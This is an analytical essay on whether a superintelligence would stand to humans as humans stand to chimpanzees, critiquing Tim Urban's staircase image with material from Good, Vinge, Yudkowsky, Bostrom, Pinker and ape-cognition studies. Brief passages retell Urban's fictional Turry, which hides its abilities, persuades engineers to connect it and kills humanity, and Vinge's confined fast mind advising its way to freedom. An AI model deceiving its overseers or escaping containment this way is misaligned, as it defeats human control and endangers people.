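# The Intelligence Staircase: Whether Superintelligence Would Be to Humans as Humans Are to Chimpanzees and Ants

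## The staircase image and the argument it carries

The intelligence staircase is an image from popular writing about artificial intelligence (AI). Living things stand on its steps, with insects near the bottom and humans near the top, and the steps above humans are for machines that people have not yet built. Writers use the image to explain superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Readers who cannot picture such an intellect can picture a chimpanzee looking at a city, and the writer asks them to imagine being in the chimpanzee's place.

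The best-known version comes from Tim Urban's blog, Wait But Why. *The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015), the first half of a long introduction to the subject, appeared there on 22 January 2015. The staircase comes early in the second half, and Urban draws a sweeping conclusion from it: "there is no way to know what ASI [artificial superintelligence] will do". Getting from the drawing to that conclusion requires several separate claims about animals, machines and human understanding, which depend on different evidence.

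### Urban's steps

Urban introduces the drawing as a picture of "the range of biological cognitive capacity", with places for ants, chimpanzees and humans. He asks the reader to imagine a machine on a dark green step, two above ours. Such a machine would be "only slightly superintelligent", yet its advantage over us would be as vast as ours over chimpanzees. We could never comprehend what it could do, even if it tried to explain. A machine on the second-highest step would be to humans as humans are to ants. It could spend years trying to teach us "the simplest inkling of what it knows" and fail.

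Urban expects superintelligence to be higher still. He calls it "something far beyond anything on this staircase", then marks a spot for it in another drawing and adds that it may be "a million times higher". In his account, machines would get there through an intelligence explosion, in which each gain in a machine's intelligence lets it make the next gain sooner. A machine might take years to climb from the chimpanzee's step to the next, perhaps only hours per step once it was two steps above humans, and by ten steps above us it might be climbing four steps every second.

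The staircase image gets most of its persuasive force from an example about a chimpanzee and a skyscraper. Urban first distinguishes thinking faster from thinking better. He argues that a chimpanzee's brain sped up thousands of times would still fall short of ours, because it lacks the modules for complex language, long-term planning and abstract reasoning. Even with a decade to try, he says, the chimpanzee could not work out how to assemble an intricate model with a set of custom tools, which a person can do in a few hours. Urban adds that a chimpanzee, besides being unable to build a skyscraper, can never understand that humans built one, even if it becomes familiar with both, because in its world anything so huge is part of nature.

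Urban presents these claims about chimpanzees as fact and cites no experiment for them. He calls the gap between chimpanzees and humans "tiny" compared with the range of intelligence he goes on to discuss.

He has also put the point more cautiously. Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton business school's online magazine, reported a talk in which he said that people "might not even be able to understand" what a superintelligence had done, and compared the difficulty to explaining to a chimpanzee how you built a skyscraper. "Might not" is easier to defend than "never". In the same talk he pointed out how little DNA separates humans from chimpanzees and how completely humans dominate them. Neither fact settles whether people could understand a superintelligence, because one species can control another that understands what it is doing, and a small genetic difference can have large effects on a brain.

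In a footnote to the staircase, Urban concedes that the location of the animals "isn't based on any numerical scientific data" and is only a ballpark "to get the concept across". But he still relies on the heights. He says a machine two steps above humans would be as far above them as they are above chimpanzees, and one on the second-highest step as far above them as they are above ants. He also gives a machine's speed of ascent in steps per hour. If no data support the heights, these claims have no data behind them either.

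### An older staircase, and its readers

Urban says he first drew the staircase in an earlier post, very probably Wait But Why's *Religion for the Nonreligious*, an essay on how a person without religion might grow wiser. The staircase there, which he calls a "consciousness staircase", has mostly the same animals, with green steps above the human one. It rises from a bacterium to an ant, a chicken, a monkey and a human, with aliens on the upper steps. A species one step above us might see us as we see a three-year-old child. A red alien a few steps up would regard us roughly as we regard an orangutan, and its toddlers would outmatch our most brilliant scientist. A green alien higher up might find the red one about as clever as we find a chicken, and would see humans as pre-programmed ants.

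That essay is an exercise in humility. Urban wants his readers to look at themselves from above, then divides the human step into four smaller ones and discusses how to climb them. The heights of the steps hardly matter for that purpose. But the essay already makes large claims. Urban sees no reason why the staircase should not go up forever, and he describes whatever stands above us as "Nothing we can understand better than a monkey can understand our world".

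The steps represented a different quantity when he reused the drawing. They stood for consciousness in the essay on wisdom, cognitive capacity in the AI post, and position on an "evolutionary ladder" in the Wharton report. The three quantities differ, but the creatures stayed in the same order, so the order probably owes more to a general sense of higher and lower animals than to a measurement of any one of these quantities.

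The AI posts spread quickly. By 4 February 2015, Kottke (2015) had shared both parts on his blog in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*, with a retelling in which a machine at the level of a "village idiot" improves itself to Einstein's level and beyond. In June the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with advanced AI, also directed its visitors to the posts, and Guan (2015), in *Wait But Why*, called the series "a perfect primer for the layperson". The *Timeline of AI safety*, a chronology of the field, includes the Wait But Why coverage and the founding of the AI company OpenAI among the signs that concern about AI safety was becoming mainstream that year.

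Readership figures for the staircase are harder to find. Y Combinator (2018), a start-up investor, said on its podcast that people had read Urban's posts "millions of times", but that figure combines his writing on AI, Elon Musk and the Fermi paradox (the puzzle of why nobody has found alien civilisations). Knowledge at Wharton names Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the blog's fans.

Two surveys about effective altruism give a better idea of its influence, at least within that movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and many of whom are interested in risks from AI. In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, asked people who worked on the long-term future, or might come to, how they had first encountered the movement's ideas. Some named Urban's post on superintelligence and others his post on choosing a career. In total, respondents credited his blog half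 as often as Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge part of their income to charity. The survey's analyst thought that surprisingly high for a blog. In the *EA Survey 2022*, thirty-four respondents said they had first encountered effective altruism through a blog, and Wait But Why was among the three they named most. These numbers are small and come from an unusual population, and people who found the movement through the superintelligence post do not necessarily believe in the staircase.

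### The argument in four premises

Urban does not number the steps of his reasoning. Four premises and a conclusion recover it:

1. The ranking premise: one scale of intelligence puts all minds in order.
2. The room premise: the gap between chimpanzees and humans is small beside the range open to machines above us.
3. The barrier premise: a chimpanzee cannot understand what humans do, however anyone explains it.
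4. The repetition premise: the same barrier would stand between humans and a machine on a higher step.

Conclusion: nobody can know what a superintelligence will do.

The staircase image depends on the ranking premise, since without it there is no "higher step" for a machine to occupy. Urban never argues for the premise, but he quotes a line from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, that comes close to stating it. Yudkowsky says that no problem is hard in itself, only hard "to a certain level of intelligence". On that view, every mind and every problem has a level, and comparing the two is enough to tell whether the mind can solve the problem.

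The ranking premise alone is not alarming, because humans could stand above every animal and still be one step below the best possible mind. The room premise adds a claim about distance, which requires a stronger kind of measurement. An ordinal scale shows which of two things is higher but not by how much, like finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, equal differences in score mean equal differences in the thing measured. In degrees Celsius, for example, the rise from 10 to 20 is the same as the rise from 20 to 30. The ranking premise needs only an ordinal scale, but the room premise needs an interval scale because it compares the size of one gap with the size of a whole range. "A million times higher" also requires an agreed zero point. These requirements are easy to miss in a drawing of a staircase, because every drawn step has a height even when the artist meant only to show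 an order.

There is also a way to compare minds with no single scale at all. One mind dominates another when it is at least as good on every ability compared and better on some. Take three invented minds with invented scores:

| Mind | Memory | Planning | Reading others' intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 9 | 4 |

A beats B on every ability, so A dominates B. C also dominates B. Neither A nor C dominates the other, since A has the better memory and reads intentions better, while C is the better planner. Ranking them requires deciding how much each ability counts. Simple addition gives A 21 points and C 19, but counting planning twice puts C ahead, 28 to 27. Addition also assumes that a point means the same amount everywhere on the scale. If the planning scores are only ordinal, C's 9 could be replaced with a 20, which keeps the order of the three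 planners and raises C's plain total to 30, well ahead of A. B stays last in every case, because dominance depends neither on the weights (so long as each ability counts for something) nor on the spacing of the scores. The three minds therefore don't form a staircase, since A and C are both above B but neither is above the other on every ability.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is nearer to dominance than to the staircase. A machine meets it by greatly exceeding people in virtually all domains, whether or not a single number can sum up its abilities, though dominance wouldn't allow the few exceptions that "virtually all" does. Someone sympathetic to Urban could therefore give up the ranking premise as a claim about all minds and keep much of what he wants from it, provided that humans exceed chimpanzees in nearly every domain and the machine would exceed humans in the same way.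 The room premise would still need its own defence, because one mind can dominate another by a single point.

This premise could also be false even if the others are true. Physics, the cost of computation, or the difficulty of the problems themselves might prevent any mind from getting more than a little above the human level. Chimpanzees would still rank below us and be puzzled by skyscrapers, but no machine would be far enough above us for the repetition premise to apply to it.

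### From the chimpanzee's barrier to ours

The barrier premise is about two species, and it depends on facts about chimpanzees that researchers can investigate. It does not need the ranking premise, because a chimpanzee might fail to grasp what a skyscraper is even if there were no scale of intelligence and the two kinds of mind merely differed. The ranking premise does not need the barrier premise either. If chimpanzees, suitably taught, turned out to grasp part of what people do, humans could keep their place on the stairs and machines could still climb far above them, but Urban would lose the absolute barrier that he means to apply to us. Because the barrier premise covers every way of teaching a chimpanzee ("however anyone explains it"), an animal's failure at one task under one method does not establish it.

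The argument then depends on repetition, the only one of the four premises that extends a finding about chimpanzees to humans. It could be false even if the other three were true. Urban's list of what a chimpanzee's brain lacks includes complex language and abstract reasoning, which seem to be what a mind needs to follow an explanation. If humans acquired these abilities somewhere between the chimpanzee's step and ours, there may have been only one barrier, and we may already be past it. The lower steps add little evidence for repetition. An ant grasps nothing of what a chimpanzee does, but no chimpanzee has tried to explain itself to an ant, so this is little evidence that explanation would fail between a machine and a person who can read, take notes and ask questions.

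The skyscraper example contains a reply to this. Urban's chimpanzee does not notice that it is missing anything. If humans lacked some further faculty, they presumably would not notice either, so we would expect them to feel that they could understand anything if someone explained it well, whether or not they lacked such a faculty. That is a good reason to distrust the feeling, but it is not evidence that a further faculty exists or that a machine two steps up would have it.

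Urban's comparisons also vary more than the repetition premise allows. In the AI post, a machine persuades adults as easily as an adult persuades a four-year-old, but people who hope to unplug it are like a spider that plans to starve a human by withholding its web. In the older essay, the species on the next step sees us as three-year-olds. A small child understands a fair amount of what adults say and will grow up to understand more, while a spider understands none of it. If a machine were to us as a parent is to a child, it would leave us confused about many things but informed about many others, whereas trying to teach an ant is hopeless.

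Even if all four premises are granted, the conclusion goes further than they do, because it is about prediction and they are only about understanding. A chimpanzee in a zoo can learn that the keeper brings food every morning without any notion of wages or timetables. Urban does not keep to the conclusion himself, and makes confident predictions later in the same post. He calls any human attempt to contain a superintelligence "laughable", and he tells the story of Turry, a fictional machine built to write notes by hand, which becomes superintelligent, hides the fact, talks its engineers into an internet connection and kills every human being so that nothing can interfere with its note-writing. He does treat Turry's methods as beyond us, writing that people cannot conceive of all the ways it might have sent signals to the outside world. That suggests a narrower conclusion, which his premises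 support better, that people might foresee what a superintelligence would achieve, or even what it was after, but not how it would go about it.

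## Thinking faster and thinking differently

A machine on a higher step might do what people do in less time, hold more in mind at once, or have a way of thinking that people lack. Urban mainly means the last. He grants that a superintelligence would be fast, but in Wait But Why he calls the quality of its intelligence "the true separator". The difference matters for the repetition premise, because people with enough time could catch up with a mind that was only faster, but they might be unable to understand a new kind of thought however long they worked at it. The writers Urban drew on did not all describe the same kind of machine.

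### From Good's machine to Bostrom's three forms

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which describes such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Because the definition covers only performance, a faster, bigger or differently built machine could meet it. But Good did not think speed would be enough. He thought machines at the time were faster and more accurate at routine calculation while people had more imagination, so a machine that surpassed people in everything would have to surpass them in imagination too.

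Good called the machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. An ant could not use such advice, so he must have expected people to understand at least some of what the machine told them.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind equivalent to a human one that runs much faster. He thought even this would be impossible to lock up, and compared it to a person confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. One week for the masters would give the prisoner about 19,000 years to think of helpful advice that would incidentally set the prisoner free. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed. Vinge found it hard to say what the difference was, but he suggested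 how deep it went by asking what would happen if someone ran a dog's mind at very high speed.

Urban's line about there being no hard problems comes from "Staring into the Singularity", an essay by Yudkowsky that had reached version 1.2.5 by May 2001. The essay opens with an argument about speed alone, which Papworth reproduces on her blog. Computing speed doubles every two years of work. Once machines as capable as people do the work, the first doubling takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, and the ones after that take six months, three months and so on. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, which would contain infinitely many doublings. By Yudkowsky's figures, computers would match the raw processing power of the human brain in 2021, so the series would start then and end in 2025. The four-year total depends on every doubling requiring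 the same two years of work at human speed. Even if that were so, thirty doublings would make a machine a billion times faster but might not change how it thinks.

Urban quotes a different claim, that a rise in intelligence turns impossible problems into obvious ones. If the claim is meant to cover every problem, it conflicts with the view of computer scientists, who have strong grounds to think that no computing system, however smart, could solve certain problems efficiently. Cryptography relies on such problems, as the investment firm Pebblebed notes on its blog. If the only way to solve a puzzle is to try every combination of a set of yes-or-no choices, each added choice doubles the work, so a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices in the same time. In the forum thread *Does your 2nd sentence hold recursively?*, one participant calls a quotation of this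 sort "formally wrong", and another defends a weaker version, that some possible mind would find every problem people have solved so far obvious. Yudkowsky later declared everything he had written in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", which includes the essay.

Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing thinker or organisation across very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Only the third needs a new or better kind of thought. Urban keeps speed and quality but leaves out the collective form, which is a serious omission because much of what people have over chimpanzees is collective. No single person,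 for example, knows how to make everything that goes into a skyscraper. Vinge counted networks of people and computers among the routes to superhuman intelligence, and guessed in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

Speed is harder to measure than these definitions suggest. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers a device that needs 1,000 transistor operations in a row to imitate one firing of a neuron. If a transistor switches a billion times a second and a neuron fires a hundred times, the device would still run ten thousand times faster than a brain. But the forum essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* calls it sloppy to infer from the speed of their chips that AI systems think faster.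 It recommends counting the arithmetic operations a system does per second, and estimates 10¹⁵ for one person and 8 × 10²⁴ for all eight billion. Those figures measure capacity, but not how soon one mind would finish one thought.

### Urban's modules

Urban attributes the difference in quality to modules for language, planning and abstract reasoning that he thinks chimpanzees lack. A module is a part of the mind with its own job, such as the visual system. He is therefore claiming a difference in kind, since a brain either has a module or lacks it. Yet he calls the result a "small difference in intelligence quality", and the staircase represents it as the height of a step. If humans are a step above chimpanzees because they have three extra modules, a machine on the next step should have a fourth. Urban does not suggest what the fourth would be, or why it would put a machine as far above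 us as we are above chimpanzees.

Other explanations of the human advantage need no new modules. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* lists general causes that raise many mental abilities together, such as brain size and the insulation of nerve fibres, and suggests that they matter even more between species than between people. Among people, the correlation between brain size and intelligence is only about 0.2, so size accounts for roughly 4 per cent of the variation. If general causes explain the gap between species, humans have more mental capacity than chimpanzees and perhaps faster nerve signals.

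Culture may also explain part of the human advantage over chimpanzees. *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, an announcement of a later paper by Yudkowsky, lists as an open problem how much of that advantage comes from greater individual intelligence and how much from a one-time gain our ancestors made when they became able to accumulate knowledge. A one-time gain would weaken the repetition premise, because it could not happen to us again. Only research on apes and people can settle how much each cause contributed. Urban's modules are one hypothesis among several.

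### A thousand years as a dog

Vinge asks whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would add up to any human insight. He plainly expects the answer no. Written out, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Take a dog's mind, change only its speed, and let it live through a thousand years of its own time.
2. It would still reach no human insight.
3. Speed is therefore not what separates human minds from dogs' minds.
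4. A human mind run at great speed would likewise lack whatever a better mind has.
5. A strongly superhuman machine would therefore differ from a fast human much as a human differs from a fast dog.

At Vinge's ratio of a million to one for the prisoner, the thousand years would take less than nine hours. Hardly anyone would dispute the second step. People have kept dogs for more than ten thousand years, and those dogs together have produced no science.

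But the dog could fail for several reasons, and extra speed removes none of them. The fast dog still forgets most of what happens to it, cannot write anything down, and has no language in which to pass on what it has worked out. Much of its thousand years might be one dog's decade repeated a hundred times. Vinge says something similar about people elsewhere in the essay. He warns that an immortal whose mind stayed at the same capacity would have no room to grow, and after a few thousand years would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person.

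A fairer comparison would put a human under the dog's conditions. A child who grew up with no language, company or tools would probably not produce geometry either, even if a faster mind gave that child a thousand years of thinking. The brain matters too, since no amount of schooling will teach a dog geometry. Extra time helps a human because a human brain can learn a language and, through it, what earlier people learned. Speed alone therefore achieves little in a mind that cannot store and build on what it learns, so the dog argument does support its third step.

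The fourth step needs further support, because humans already have the ability that the dog lacks. People in the year 2000 had much the same brains as people in 1000, yet humans worked out calculus, evolution and quantum mechanics in between. A fast human civilisation would therefore be much better placed than a fast dog. Some other mind might still have thoughts that such a civilisation would never reach, but the example of the dog does not show that one would.

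Vinge adds in brackets that a dog's mind "cleverly rewired" and then run at high speed might do something different. He does not say what the rewiring would add, and it could be a longer memory or wider attention as easily as a new kind of faculty. He attributes humans' lead over animals to both ability and speed. Animals can adapt and invent, he writes, but often no faster than natural selection works. People can model the world and try out possibilities in their heads, and this new ability lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. He then predicts that machines running the same simulations at much higher speeds would take us as far from our past as we are from the lower animals. Here speed alone opens a gap as wide as the one between humans and animals, which is hard to reconcile with his dog example. A contributor to *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity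 discussion* tries to repair the argument by adding that the machines' simulations would also be larger, more complex and more detailed than anything a human mind can model. This amendment is plausible, and it makes the difference one of capacity.

### Familiar thinking with better equipment

Some critics of the word "superintelligence" think it stands only for speed and capacity. They say its advocates promise a new kind of mind but, when giving details, list fast processors, large memories, knowledge that passes instantly between copies, and machines that improve their own programs. Each of these helps a mind do kinds of thinking that people already do. On this view, a superintelligence could still be very dangerous, because a familiar fault such as pursuing a badly chosen goal does more damage in a machine that acts within milliseconds and controls a power grid. But people could study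 the fault and guard against it.

The dispute is older than Urban's posts. In the mailing-list post *PHIL: Counter-Yudkowsky*, the pseudonymous Twirlip of Greymist (1996) had seen no evidence that belief in thoughts people are intrinsically unable to understand was "anything more than religious faith". Yudkowsky replied with the example of a man who has lost the part of the brain that handles vision and cannot even remember seeing. He argued that this man could comprehend an Escher picture only intellectually, by working out how its parts constrain one another. In the same way, he wrote, superhuman minds might casually invent things that a person with unlimited memory would need billions of lifetimes to trace. He said only that it was too early to tell whether there are things people could never comprehend at all.

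This reply includes a large concession, because the person with unlimited memory does eventually understand the idea. But the concession may matter little in practice, since someone who needs billions of lifetimes to understand an idea is hardly better off than someone who never can.

Two years later, Yudkowsky (1998) gave a stronger answer to the equipment view in *Singularity Analysis*, arguing that extra resources can change the concepts a mind thinks with. He expected that a brain with more neurons devoted to an ability would work faster, search more widely and perceive in finer detail. It could also break a concept into its parts and reason about them directly. He imagined six billion people who know a trillion words between them, and a machine that has heard only a hundred words but has worked out the concept of a letter, which applies to every possible word.

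His other example joins Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading chess player, to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him. At first, this combined player wonders how to get a queen to some square and goes blank for a fraction of a second while the computer examines a million moves. If the two were joined more closely, Kasparov's impression of each position would already include the results of the search. He would still consider about a dozen positions, but they would be the dozen most plausible futures five moves ahead.

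Yudkowsky's claim about neurons has little support. He thought it highly probable because of evidence he had personally witnessed, but admitted that it would be hard to prove without further experiments. The chess example does not depend on this claim, and it answers the equipment view on that view's own terms, since more of an ordinary resource gives the player something new to think with. The example of letters is less useful to a defender of the staircase. It shows that a more powerful mind might discover a concept first, but most children can learn what a letter is, so a concept that is hard to discover can still be easy to use.

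### Four variables and four hundred

A hypothetical case shows when extra capacity leaves people unable to keep up. Suppose a person can keep four interacting variables in mind and a machine can keep 400. Four variables form six pairs, and 400 form 79,800. Suppose also that both face a panel of 400 switches that control a lamp.

In the simplest version, the lamp lights when more than half of the switches are on. The person, who watches a few switches at a time, might never notice this, while the machine sees it at once. But the machine can explain the rule in one sentence, and the person then has the same concept as the machine and can apply it by keeping a running count.

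Next, suppose that each switch and each pair of switches has its own weight, and that the lamp lights when the weights of all the switches and pairs that are on add up to more than some threshold. Unless the weights follow a simpler pattern, the rule consists of 80,200 separate numbers, which would fill 160 pages at 500 to a page. The person can still check any setting of the panel. With half the switches on, there are 200 single weights and 19,900 pair weights to add, which takes about 28 hours at five seconds each. A person sped up a million times could get the right answer in a tenth of a second, about as promptly as the machine. But that person would still have no picture of the panel, like the man who works out the Escher. The machine may take in the whole panel as a single object and use it as one element in a further thought.

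More capacity does not remove every limit. The panel has about 10¹²⁰ possible settings, too many for either the machine or the person to run through, so both depend on patterns.

The equipment view fits the first lamp well. It fits the second less well, because there more ordinary working memory lets one mind see what another can only calculate. Even so, the person can verify each answer, which is more than Urban thinks we could do. Evidence could show how often the world resembles the second lamp, but it is a philosophical question whether people could understand everything with pencil, paper and enough time, as the universality claim holds.

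### Tyson's DNA and Son's goldfish

The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson bases his version of the comparison on the small genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees, usually put at one or two per cent of their DNA. He asks his audience to imagine beings who differ from us by the same amount in the same direction, and whose toddlers can do what our best physicists do. In his example, a small change in the makeup of a mind produces a very large change in what it can think, which is close to Urban's idea of quality.

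The phrase "in the same direction" is a problem because a percentage of DNA has no direction. A creature that differs from us by a per cent or two can be a chimpanzee. Some changes of that size might produce a cleverer animal, but a great many others would produce one that was no cleverer or could not live. We therefore cannot infer from the figure how large the next step would be, or whether there is one. The example may still make his audience feel less sure of themselves.

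Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, has forecast a superintelligence ten thousand times as intelligent as humans, beside which people would be like goldfish beside people. ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are* attributes an earlier goldfish comparison to Vinge, that post-human intelligence would be as unknowable to us as our civilisation is to a goldfish. Vinge's comparison illustrates a failure to understand, while Son's comes with a multiple, which needs a unit. If Son is counting something like neurons or calculations per second, he is predicting more capacity, which may or may not bring new kinds of thought. If he means intelligence itself, nobody has a unit for measuring how many times more intelligent a machine is than a person.

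Both men used an animal to convey how large the gap between humans and superintelligence would be. The goldfish implies a far larger gap than the chimpanzee, and neither speaker's number is a reason to prefer one comparison to the other.

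## Whether animal species can be ranked on one scale

The comparisons with chimpanzees, ants and goldfish all depend on a ranking of animals that is much older than the study of animal minds. Aristotle set it out in his *Historia Animalium* in the fourth century BC, and it became known as the scala naturae, or ladder of nature. *Has Scala Naturae Thinking Come Between Neuropsychology and Comparative Neuroscience?* (Marino, 2003) describes a ladder with lifeless objects at the bottom, followed by plants, "lower" animals such as invertebrates, "higher" animals such as vertebrates, and then humans. Above humans are angels and, in many versions, God, whereas Urban's staircase puts machines in the angels' place.

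Europeans were not alone in ranking animals this way. In the sixteenth century, the Chinese physician Li Shizhen arranged the animals in his compendium of medicines from insects through fish, reptiles, birds and beasts to humans. He described the sequence as running "from humble to noble", according to *Before Linnaeus and Darwin* (2026). Neither order came from tests of what animals can learn or work out. They could still be right, just as people knew that elephants were heavier than mice before weighing either.

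### A tree instead of a ladder

In 1969 the psychologists William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell complained that researchers comparing the behaviour of different species were still using the ladder, although biologists had given it up. Harry Harlow, one of the most influential of those researchers, had written in 1958 that animals' success on learning problems would roughly match their positions on the "phylogenetic scale", a newer name for much the same ranking. Hodos and Campbell replied that living species form a branching tree. In a passage that Marino quotes, they wrote that primates "represent only one of the many lines of vertebrates" that have survived to the present.

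On the evolutionary tree, chimpanzees and humans are separate branches from a common ancestor that lived millions of years ago, and both have kept evolving. A chimpanzee is therefore not an earlier stage of a human. Where the two differ today, humans may have gained an ability, chimpanzees may have lost one, or both may have changed. Dewey (2007), in an introductory psychology text, applies the point to minds. Cats did not descend from rats, and each animal thinks in its own way. Contrary to what the ladder suggests, a slightly smarter rat would not think like a cat, nor a smart cat like a monkey, nor a smart monkey like a dull human.

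This objection counts against one part of Urban's story, in which a machine climbs from the chimpanzee's step to the human one. The evolutionary tree gives no reason to think that a mind must pass through chimpanzee thought to reach human thought.

The premise that species can be ranked still holds, however, because a ranking doesn't require one species to descend from another. A cheetah, a horse and a tortoise can be ranked by top speed, for example. Greenberg (1995), in *Anagenetic Theory in Comparative Psychology*, defends ranking animals on these grounds. He sorts them mainly by how far they can change their behaviour, into grades, or levels of organisation that separate lineages can reach independently. He divides primates, for example, into those that use no language, apes that do, and humans.

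The middle grade is a problem because it depends on upbringing as well as species. An ape that uses language does so because people trained it, so its untrained sister would belong one grade lower. Greenberg admits that the criteria for grades are subjective. He also quotes two biologists who measure an organism's complexity by how many different types of component it has, and claim only a "partial ordering" of species. In a partial order, some pairs have no ranking, like minds A and C in the invented table of scores, but a staircase requires every pair to be ranked.

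Diogo, Ziermann and Linde-Medina (2015), in *A reflection on the scala naturae*, also suggest that evolutionary biologists have tended to move from the extreme of the ladder to the opposite one. A biologist can reject the ladder as a history of life and still think that a crow is better at solving problems than a sponge. Only tests of the animals can show how their problem-solving compares.

### Pinker's gadgets

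In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that fears of a machine takeover rest on a "muzzy conception of intelligence" that owes more to the Great Chain of Being than to modern science. He argued that people with this conception imagine intelligence as a potion that different creatures possess in different amounts. They reason that humans used their greater intelligence to dominate animals, so a machine with more intelligence than humans would dominate us.

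Pinker finds two fallacies in this. One is to confuse intelligence with motivation, since a very capable machine need not want to rule anybody. That may be a good reply to some fears of AI, but it doesn't affect the staircase argument, because none of the four premises is about what a machine wants. The other fallacy is to treat intelligence as a "boundless continuum of potency" that can solve any problem. Pinker thinks intelligence is a set of gadgets, each with the knowledge for a particular task, such as finding food, winning friends or bringing up children. A computer may have some of our gadgets but not others, and some that we lack.

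This second charge is against the ranking premise, but it needs evidence, because an idea with medieval origins may still be true. Urban also explains the human advantage by modules, so he and Pinker agree that minds have parts but disagree about whether those parts combine into one overall level of intelligence. Pinker compares the fear of AI to a worry that jets, having surpassed eagles at flying, will swoop down and seize our cattle. So even he ranks jets above eagles at flying, although only eagles can land on a branch.

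Pinker also overstates how far scientists have abandoned the one-scale view, which he attributes to the Great Chain of Being. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025) criticizes that view but calls something close to it the dominant paradigm in comparative psychology. Researchers in this tradition study general capacities such as flexibility, insight and problem solving, and they expect these to vary by degree across the whole tree of life. Some of them liken the differences between species to the differences in intelligence between people.

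### Ayumu and the nine students

If minds are sets of gadgets, one of a chimpanzee's gadgets could be better than ours. The best-known candidate is the memory of a young chimpanzee called Ayumu. Inoue and Matsuzawa's *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007) describes tests of three mothers and their young at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute. The animals first learned to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the main test, five numerals appeared at random positions for a fraction of a second before white squares covered them, and the player had to touch the squares in numerical order. A player who guessed would succeed once in 120 attempts on average.

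Inoue and Matsuzawa compared Ayumu, his mother Ai and nine university students at exposures of 650, 430 and 210 milliseconds. The shortest exposure leaves hardly any time to move the eyes. The students and Ai got worse as the exposure shortened, and at 210 milliseconds they were right on only 20 to 40 per cent of trials. Ayumu scored about 79 per cent at that exposure, and his accuracy was almost the same at all three. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than human adults.

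In the Live Science article *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans*, Matsuzawa said that many people, including biologists, still believed humans to be "superior to chimpanzees in all cognitive functions". Finding just one cognitive function in which humans are not superior would refute that belief.

But Ayumu had practised similar tasks for many sessions before the final measurements, while the students had not practised at all. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, trained two people on the task, and both matched Ayumu's accuracy. In another experiment, published in 2010, two trained students did substantially better than Ayumu. The original claim spread more widely than the correction. Read, Manrique and Walker, in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, describe claims that chimpanzees match or exceed humans as widespread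 in both academic writing and the press. Collins, in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, retracted a blog post in which he had judged the chimpanzees better at the task.

Longer sequences leave some doubt. For *The Chimp Challenge*, Roberts and Quillinan put a version of the test online and collected about 16,500 trials from some 170 players. On five numerals, 66 players came within 5 per cent of Ayumu's score. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers looked for such players among those who already had high scores, and because the online numerals always ran 1, 2, 3 and so on without gaps, which made the task easier. With nine numerals, players succeeded on 75 of 2,347 attempts, or 3 per cent, and the best player managed 18 per cent. Matsuzawa has reported chimpanzee scores of 80 per cent with eight numerals.

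Half of the online players completed 24 trials or fewer, so nobody knows how well a person with Ayumu's years of training would do at eight numerals. The task also measures more than memory. In *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* (2023), chimpanzees made more mistakes as the researchers added numerals, even when every numeral stayed visible, which suggests that the order itself was hard for them.

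The claim that chimpanzees have better memories than humans no longer holds for five numerals, and for eight it rests mostly on one remarkable animal. If the claim were true, humans would no longer match or beat chimpanzees at every mental task, but the two species could still be ranked by an overall score, which allows for exceptions. Defenders of the ranking would then have to say how much weight to give remembering eight numerals after a glance compared with, say, planning a journey.

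### Apes and small children

Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) made a broader comparison, giving one battery of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, judging which of two amounts was larger, or choosing a tool that would work. Others were social, such as copying a solution, following a gaze, or understanding what someone was trying to do.

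The children and the chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, getting about two thirds of trials correct. On the social tasks, the children got roughly three quarters right and both ape species got about a third. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with others, which let children acquire the rest of their culture's knowledge. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of task.

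Critics objected that humans tested both the children and the apes, so only the apes had to follow the gaze of another species. The children had also grown up in families where people pointed at things and showed them how to do things. Some of the gap on the social tests may therefore come from the testing conditions or upbringing.

The children's age also limits the result. An adult human would beat an adult chimpanzee on many physical problems, so the battery does not show that the two species end up equal in physical reasoning. But a two-year-old who is about level with a chimpanzee in physical reasoning can be well above it in social reasoning, so a single step on the staircase could not describe both abilities.

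### The search for a general factor

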